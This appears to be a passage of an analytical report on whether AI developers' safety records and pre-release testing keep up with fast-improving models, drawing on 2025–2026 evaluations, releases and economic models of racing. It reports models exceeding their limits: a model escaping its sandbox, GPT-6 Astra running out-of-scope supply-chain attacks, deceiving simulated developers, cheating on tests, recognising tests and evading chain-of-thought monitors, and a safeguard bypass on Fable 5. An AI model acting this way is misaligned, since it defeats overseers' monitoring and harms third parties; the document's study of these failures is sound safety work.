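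Brockman's checkpoints would not solve this problem. Suppose that models improve by 12 points a year and a proper study of each takes three months. When researchers finish a study, the newest model will be three points ahead of the one they studied. If the company made that gain in three small releases instead of one large one, users would face fewer surprises, but the research would be just as far behind. It can catch up only if researchers work faster or the models improve more slowly. In 2026 OpenAI argued that the world should be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society's resilience could keep pace.

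### When holding a model back adds to the danger

A company that delays a model's public release often keeps using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, argues that the delay can then do more harm than good. The post is concerned with the risk that an AI, or a few people controlling one, will seize power. In its simplified account, a company uses a model internally to help develop a stronger one, which could seize power after its public release. But the earlier model may already have determined the stronger one's goals. Checks at public release would then come too late, particularly if the stronger model could pass them by pretending to be safe.

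In the meantime, the public would know less about what AI can do. Governments would have less reason to prepare, outside researchers could not study the strongest models, and the company would have abilities nobody else had. The post's example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author thought Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

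Anthropic had given some outsiders access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which let software companies find and repair flaws before hackers could exploit them. The post argues that such limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release, including broad awareness of what the model can do. But for security flaws, a delay should give defenders a head start. An immediate public release would have given attackers the same tool before anyone had repaired the flaws.

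The author accepts that delaying a public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the medium term and suspects that delay makes things worse in the long term. The author thinks perhaps the greatest drawback of a public release is that competitors can use the model to speed up their own research. The post is tentative, and its conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. It advises against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

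This is a good reason to apply caution earlier, though not necessarily to release a model sooner. A developer can learn about some dangers by widening access inside the company, but about others only by letting outsiders use the model. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model through monitored internal use, without releasing it to the public, although the model did once get out of its sandbox and post its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI could not have discovered GPT-3's medical spammers through internal use, because its own staff were not using the model to sell dubious medicines.

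If a model can automate AI research, the author would prefer that companies release it publicly before using it for that research, so that it first works where less is at stake. Tarn could follow the more modest part of this advice by restoring its eight weeks of testing and not using the fifth model to develop the sixth until the tests were finished. If its engineers used the fifth model during those weeks, the delay would protect customers from the model's faults, but some of those faults might already have passed into the sixth.

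## What changes as models approach general capability?

Developers' safe records come mostly from sub-general models, which do well only in some domains or on short tasks. Near-general models approach the level of skilled humans across most intellectual work. If a safe record stops being a useful guide somewhere between the two, Tarn needs to know when models reach that point. But there is no agreed line between sub-general and near-general models, and measurements from 2026 show both a steady climb and a sudden jump.

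### A steady climb and a sudden jump

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024, so judging by the index alone, Astra is an ordinary next step in the series.

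ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation tested Astra on its standard set-up, and Astra scored 62.7%.

Both results can be right, because a score on one test doesn't rise in proportion to ability. Suppose a model's odds of solving a puzzle multiply by about 2.6 every month. Its scores over six months would be 0.5%, 1.3%, 3.4%, 8.4%, 19.5%, 39% and 62.7%. The model improves steadily, but it seems unable to do the test for the first three months and then seems to learn suddenly over the next three. An index smooths this out by combining easy tests with hard ones, so that some scores are always rising while others are near zero or 100%. Some of the real jump may also have come from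 developers who worked on such puzzles once the test existed.

Many dangerous abilities resemble the single test more than the index, because they require every step in a chain to succeed. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a 30-step break-in about once in 800 attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed about 4% of the time, at 95% about 21%, and at 99% about 74%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, saw a change at least this abrupt on Zero Energy, its simulation of a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Sol's results, though accurate for Sol, were a poor guide to what the next model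 could do.

Particular dangers can therefore change suddenly even when the index is smooth. The unknown level T, at which the earlier calculations assumed that models become dangerous, probably differs for hacking, biology and deception. A company's models could pass one of these levels while their overall progress looked normal.

### Longer work without supervision

METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI lists these estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

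A person can easily check the result of a model's four-minute task before using it, but on a task of many hours, the model may take thousands of actions before anyone looks. The median successful run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the models devised their own methods of attack.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unauthorised each time it acts. The chance that it does so at least once is 0.1% in a task of 10 actions and 18% in a task of 2,000. If the developer halves the chance per action, the risk in the longer task is still nearly 10%. So a model can misbehave half as often per action as its predecessor and still misbehave in far more of its tasks, because customers give it longer ones.

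A model that works on a task for two days will also run into more restrictions than one that answers a single question, and it will have more time to try to get around them. The long-running model that OpenAI suspended in 2026 caused trouble by persisting at restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

### Tests that models have outgrown

By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks in a test, the testers learn only that its limit lies beyond those tasks.

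This makes it hard to tell how large a step each release is. If Tarn's fourth model could manage 15-hour tasks and its fifth could manage 60-hour ones, a test that stopped at 16 hours would make them look almost equal. Tarn would think it was taking a small step when it was taking a large one, and a large step is riskier under every belief about T considered earlier.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network meant to stay ahead of models' abilities, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

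In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By 2026, AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

The Zero Energy result probably overstates the danger to real companies in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, one Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' performance.

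Scores can mislead for other reasons too. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut may score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure, although its ability to find shortcuts may itself be dangerous. AISI has also shown that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power. A developer that kept the same computing limit from one model to the next could therefore underestimate both what the new model can do and how much it has improved.

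### Recognising tests and avoiding monitors

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, its measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate could have been higher, because researchers can count only the cases where a model shows some sign of this recognition.

The ability to recognize a test is hard to separate from general competence. A model that can work out the purpose of a vaguely described job may also be able to work out that the job is artificial. AISI put an open-source agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

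When a model recognises a test, testers have to work out how it would behave if it didn't think it was being watched, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The model may behave exactly the same elsewhere, but testers can't assume that it will.

Developers also watch models in use. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and developers run systems that monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors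 on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They show that the model can evade a monitor, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text. It nevertheless said that it took the trend seriously and that developers needed ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

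Even if Astra never tries to evade a monitor, its developer learns less from a month without an alarm. Suppose a developer is initially 80% confident that a model is safe, and that an unsafe model would cause one serious incident a month. If the monitors catch 90% of such incidents, a month without an alarm raises the developer's confidence to about 98%. If they catch only half, its confidence rises to about 89%. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could have less reason to trust its newer model even with the same monitors and the same clean log.

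### Danger before release

A model's public record starts when outsiders begin to use it, but the model can do harm earlier, while its developer is training, testing or using it internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face breach that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. He expected a clever model with bad aims to do damage as early as training or internal tests.

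Weak models could do little inside a company because people had to copy out their answers and act on them. Near-general models write code, run experiments and operate the company's systems directly. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from Backlist, describes METR's investigation of the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR considered what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

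*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that an AI would need to be more capable to seize power from inside a company than after a public release. But it predicts that companies would struggle to keep such an AI from the public once they had built it. The AI might escape or influence the decision about its own release, and competitors would add pressure to launch.

Reviews can also fall behind the models in internal use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR noted that neither the report nor its own review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic was already using a version of it internally. Even a good review of that report could therefore give no assurance about the most capable model in use at the company.

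For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment check that could block the model's internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. These measures move part of the release decision earlier, before the new model has any record.

A company's public record is also selective. If the company holds back models that misbehave internally, its launch record will look better than its models are as a whole. Holding those models back is sensible, but the company should still count them when judging the next one.

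### Models that speed up their successors

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up AI development. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

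The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

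METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

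Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to know by how much.

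METR's finding may be compatible with the steady rise of Epoch's index. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that publicly available models could still fit a steady trend. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anyone who judged continuity from released models alone would therefore have seen only the slower progress. In the spring, Todd had thought it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, as he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

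A faster pace makes past evidence less useful even if every model resembles the one before it. In the earlier example, models improved by 12 points a year, so a three-month study left researchers three points behind the newest model. At double the pace, they would be six points behind. If the company kept launching every three months, each launch would also bring twice as large an improvement.

A few weeks after METR's report, Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reported that Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay gives safety researchers only six weeks of extra work unless AI speeds them up as well. AI may help them less than it helps people who build models, because checking whether a model is safe is harder than checking whether its code runs.

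METR also examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration of research. Anthropic may have been right that the models were safe, but late to notice that their safety record would soon be out of date.

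### Is smarter still safer?

In Nick Bostrom's story, smarter AI is safer up to a pivot point and more dangerous beyond it. Some test results from September 2026 suggest greater safety and others greater danger, even for the same model.

AISI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulated security test before the model's public release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (spreading harmful code through software that other people use) on targets outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities and deceived simulated software developers. Nine months earlier, in December 2025, AISI had reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

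Some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack, because a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail to finish it. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, since a model that is no more willing to attack than its predecessor is still more dangerous once its attacks start to work.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then clarified in the instructions what was in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It may have been more willing both to ask and to accept a poor answer.

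The tests ran without the filters that normally block such attacks. Astra may also have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI considered the main limitation. Detecting a simulation could make a model attack more freely, because nothing is real, or behave better, because it may be under test. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

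The evidence that more capable models are safer comes mainly from OpenAI. It replayed more than 54,000 tasks like those its staff give its coding system and flagged signs of serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra harder to trick with instructions hidden in web pages, less likely to take destructive actions and more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

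Over several generations of models, the time independent experts at AISI needed to find a jailbreak that worked across a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. But they still found a way past the protections of every system they tested. The improvement came partly from filters and training that developers added, so it doesn't show that intelligence by itself makes a model safer.

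OpenAI's count has weaknesses too. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though its total was lower. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. If the system that raised the flags had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Nobody has reported such a large fall in the detection rate, but OpenAI's findings on monitoring make it unwise to assume the rate did not fall at all.

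A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from everyday tasks, and criticises Anthropic for having done so. The objection is valid for rare, high-stakes situations, which everyday tasks seldom include. But most people use models for everyday tasks, so it still helps to know that a model does fewer harmful things on those tasks.

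OpenAI's and AISI's results are compatible because they come from different situations. Astra may make fewer serious mistakes in ordinary office work but be more dangerous in a hacking exercise where it can succeed and the limits are easy to ignore. A model with fewer incidents can also do more harm in total. If each of Astra's 34 flagged incidents did three times as much damage as each of Sol's 73, Astra's total harm would be about 40% higher.

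Smarter models have therefore been safer on the kinds of failure that developers knew about and trained against, but not in AISI's test of a model with more power to act. These results show that a developer can't cite improvement on one set of problems as evidence about another, but not that Astra has passed Bostrom's pivot, which concerns a machine whose intelligence makes it more dangerous overall. AISI based its methods partly on earlier incidents, and it called finding failures that no previous model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

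### Does the decisive attempt differ in kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that once an AI could kill everyone, safety methods must work on the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach for repairs after launch. A probe or a safety method can pass its tests and still fail, because conditions in space differ from those in the laboratory and an AI that could kill everyone differs from every AI that could not.

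This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between failures that people survive and can learn from and failures that they don't survive. Steady progress could still lead from the first kind to the second, so a smooth rise in Epoch's index is a poor reply to their argument.

The breaches of 2026 fit the intermediate stages that Barnett and colleagues expect, and they give people who expect continuity a better reply. Models exceeded their instructions and got into real systems while people could still detect them, stop them and study what had happened. Anyone who expected models to behave perfectly until a disaster has to explain why these models misbehaved.

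Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these failures came from systems too weak to win, and that correcting them may only produce models that hide better. The two sides therefore disagree most about whether a correction that works on one model will still work on a stronger one.

The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI tests new models against the jailbreaks that defeated earlier ones, and it reports that Astra is much more robust than Sol. This fits the continuity that Barnett and colleagues expect, but a jailbreak is an attack by a user, and the model has no reason to help it succeed. Monitoring a model's reasoning is closer to the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because the model itself could defeat the monitoring. OpenAI found that one monitoring method worked less well on Astra than on Sol.

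Continuous progress also helps only if developers have time to learn from each model and fix the problems they find. Suppose an AI that can cause a serious but survivable incident must improve by 20 points on some capability scale before it can seize power. At 10 points a year, people would have two years to find out whether their fixes worked. At 40 points a year, they would have six months, and might spend three of them studying a model that the company had already replaced.

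## Has checking before release kept up with the models?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 29 days later, according to DrMBL's *GPT-5.6 Release Preview*, a post on a developers' blog. GPT-5.1 had come about three months after GPT-5. By the post's count, the series had six major releases in about ten months, or roughly one every two months. Anthropic kept a similar pace in 2026, announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and releasing Claude Fable 5 63 days later, on 9 June.

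A month of use reveals little even about the model people are using. If GPT-5.1 had a fault that caused one serious incident every 90 days on average, there would still have been a 72% chance of no such incident in the 29 days before GPT-5.2 launched. OpenAI also had to decide whether to release GPT-5.2 before the launch, when GPT-5.1's record was even shorter. A company that releases models this quickly has to rely mainly on what it finds before release.

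### How long testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with later models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks.

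Those eight people were anonymous, but METR's public statements fit their account. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Two months later, METR tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to have produced higher scores.

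Anthropic's outside testers had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks, which just meets that standard.

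The companies describe their testing of the June 2026 models by effort or depth of access instead of weeks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. METR (2026) received the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, along with a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought.

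| Model | Released | Testing before release | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | City AM |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Several months, with more than 100 outside testers | OpenAI, for the OECD |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week for METR, with an earlier version | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | "A relatively short time" for METR | TechCrunch |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | One week for outside testers | Charnock and colleagues |
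| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week for AISI and Apollo Research | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Final model, version without guardrails and raw chain of thought for METR | METR |

The table probably exaggerates the decline. GPT-4's six months seem to cover all of its testing, while most of the later figures cover only the time that one or two outside groups had. The company's own staff may have tested for longer. But outside testers did not get more time as the models became harder to test. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days where they used to get weeks.

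According to Charnock and colleagues, a tester with three weeks or less can try familiar prompts and public benchmarks, and will usually find only the obvious problems. It takes longer to design a new test, build the tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong. But during a longer test period the company may keep changing the model, and the testers may end up reporting on a version that nobody will use.

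Testers can also get less done in a week than they used to. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's simulated company network lasted 42.6 hours, so a tester limited to one such attempt at a time would fit about four into a week. Axios reports that several groups often have to share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, so they can't run everything at once. Harder tests also cost more. The evaluation company EquiStamp said a client wanted a test in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. It would have to buy those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

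Outside evaluators have gained deeper access in at least one case. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reported that they rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought or even basic documents about its training. By June, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning. Even so, Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could not reliably estimate its abilities, according to R&D World. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

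Calendar time is a poor measure of automated testing, which can run on many chips at once. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which unlock many kinds of harmful help at once. That would take a thousand chips about 29 days, or ten thousand chips about three. OpenAI said it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release, which is plausible. But a search for jailbreaks tests whether users can get past the safeguards, and would not reveal what the model might do unprompted on a two-day task.

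### What the public could read

Developers now publish far more about their tests than they did in 2023, though unevenly. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight documents from four developers to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from test results to the decision to release. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI openly acknowledged that its safeguards were limited and brittle, but it relied heavily on examples. Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4 explains why the company applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could give the level of help with weapons of mass destruction that calls for these protections, but it could not rule this out.

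A longer card isn't necessarily more useful, and Samadi points out that length can make the reasoning harder to find. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is short, and readers need a separate report to learn how the company judged the model against its thresholds. Meta's report on Muse Spark is long, but it separates the model's risk before safeguards from its risk after them, which developers often blur. Meta concludes that the model probably posed a high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards were added, and an acceptable one afterwards.

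The weakest documentation came in spring 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, calling the release experimental, but published a model card only about three weeks later, so people were using the model without any account of its safety tests. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared five recent cards and notes that Llama 4's covers critical risks and safeguards but also emphasises topics such as environmental footprint, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five. Across 100 model cards, the same study found technical categories of information more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often less than half the time. A card with little safety information doesn't prove that the developer did little testing, but when the weights are public, the developer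 can't withdraw the model if a reader spots a gap.

### Weaker promises and stronger precautions

The companies also changed their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explaining that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on.

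Anthropic's change also makes METR's count of safety frameworks out of date. In December 2025, METR listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development and release, but two months later Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that METR had read. By that December, the number of published frameworks had grown from the three that METR studied in August 2024 to twelve, and twenty companies had promised to publish one. Only seven of the twelve commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full capabilities, which is the commitment most at risk when testers have only a week.

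Other decisions were more cautious. In April 2025, according to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group placed o3 and o4-mini below the High threshold in all three fields it tracks. In July the company treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Miles Brundage had feared that OpenAI would demand overwhelming evidence of danger before acting, but in these two cases it acted on suspicion. A High rating adds safeguards to a release, however, without giving testers more time.

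Anthropic made the most restrictive decision of the period when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing. One of the security flaws Mythos had found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mint took the warning seriously partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the project, along with Apple and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic also stood to gain. It planned to cover the first $100 million of the project's costs and eventually charge participants five times what it charged for its previous model, and its reputation would benefit if people believed that Mythos was dangerously good. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a preprint, suggests that a company may sacrifice little by choosing this kind of release. It models a contest between defenders and attackers in which the AI developer decides when each side gets a new model.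 Defenders are no safer if both sides get it together, because attackers improve too. Giving it to defenders first puts them ahead and makes attacks less frequent, and the developer still prefers this arrangement across the range of assumptions tested. However, a panel of language models estimated what each model could do, so the calculation explains the choice better than it measures the benefit.

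### Why Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a US government order, though the shutdown can look at first like the recall of a model released too early. The company had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of partners. The order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

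The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

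The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The technical account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which also reported that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But others can repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and if the comparison holds, the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

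Anthropic opposed the suspension, so it isn't evidence that the company had grown more careful. It isn't evidence that the company had grown careless either, but it does show how little a long test can establish about safeguards. Thousands of hours of attacks had found no universal jailbreak, and within three days of the launch the company was dealing with a narrower one. Anthropic had said in advance that people would find such bypasses, and it argued that recalling a model for each of them would halt new releases across the industry.

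Anthropic wrote in its defence that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use, and this argument deserves more scrutiny than the bypass itself. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge one release, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if each company accepts slightly more risk than its competitors' latest models carry, the accepted risk can rise with every generation, much as it did when NASA compared each eroded ring with the last. According to the text that METR reproduces, OpenAI's framework avoids this problem for biology by measuring the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021.

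The government also influenced the next launch. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported, and OpenAI gave Sol to a first group on 26 June. OpenAI had partners attack the safeguards before general availability, and described this period as its most extensive evaluation yet. The extra time may have been valuable, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI would have waited without the request.

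### What early weeks are worth

A company can have financial reasons to release a model quickly even if it isn't confident that the model is safe. Arguing against the government's restrictions, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose Tarn expects its fifth model to lead for 16 weeks from the day it is ready, until a competitor's next launch. Four extra weeks of testing would take up a quarter of the model's most profitable period.

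Qi models this as a problem of release timing in an unreviewed preprint labelled "preliminary and incomplete". Two firms each develop a system that gets better and safer over time, but at a slowing rate. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. Each firm would like to wait but also wants to release just before the other, which moves the first release earlier until going first is worth no more than following later with a better product.

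In Qi's worked example, a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), and future profits lose value at a rate r per year. A firm with no competitor would release after (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r) years, which is about 29 months if γ = 1 and r = 0.1. With two firms, the release time falls to about nine months if the first to release gets 60% of the market, and to about three and a half months if it gets 75%. The values of γ, r and the market shares are invented. The firms in the example know exactly how much harm an early release does, and they go ahead because most of it falls on other people.

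Qi assumes that more development always makes a system less harmful, so the calculation leaves out models that become more dangerous as they improve. In their working paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite. Development itself creates the danger, and the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances.

A firm in their model keeps developing as long as the percentage increase in profits from doing so would exceed the risk of disaster. Suppose another year would raise Tarn's profits by 15% if its competitor paused, at a 10% risk of disaster. Tarn would be tempted to continue. A monopolist, with no competitor to overtake, might gain only 8% from the same year and would stop. But if Tarn's competitor also continues, Tarn doesn't get its 15%, and both firms have taken the risk to stay roughly level.

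Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time even that hoped-for gain no longer justifies the risk. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster is certain. The paper is more about pausing development than about when to release a model, so it is most relevant to the pledge that Anthropic gave up. It opens with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world.

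### Complacency, competition or justified confidence?

The argument that the companies had good reason to test for less time seems weak for spring 2025. If it were right, one would expect them to have done as much testing in fewer days, or to have kept short tests for small updates. People who knew the tests best should also have been fairly content, but they were not. The Financial Times' sources described fewer resources as well as less time, and METR thought it had missed some of o3's ability. The argument is stronger for safeguards in 2026, when OpenAI automated much of the search for jailbreaks and Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable's protections in the month before launch. It may also be right for minor versions such as GPT-5.2, if the change from GPT-5.1 was as small as the version number suggests.

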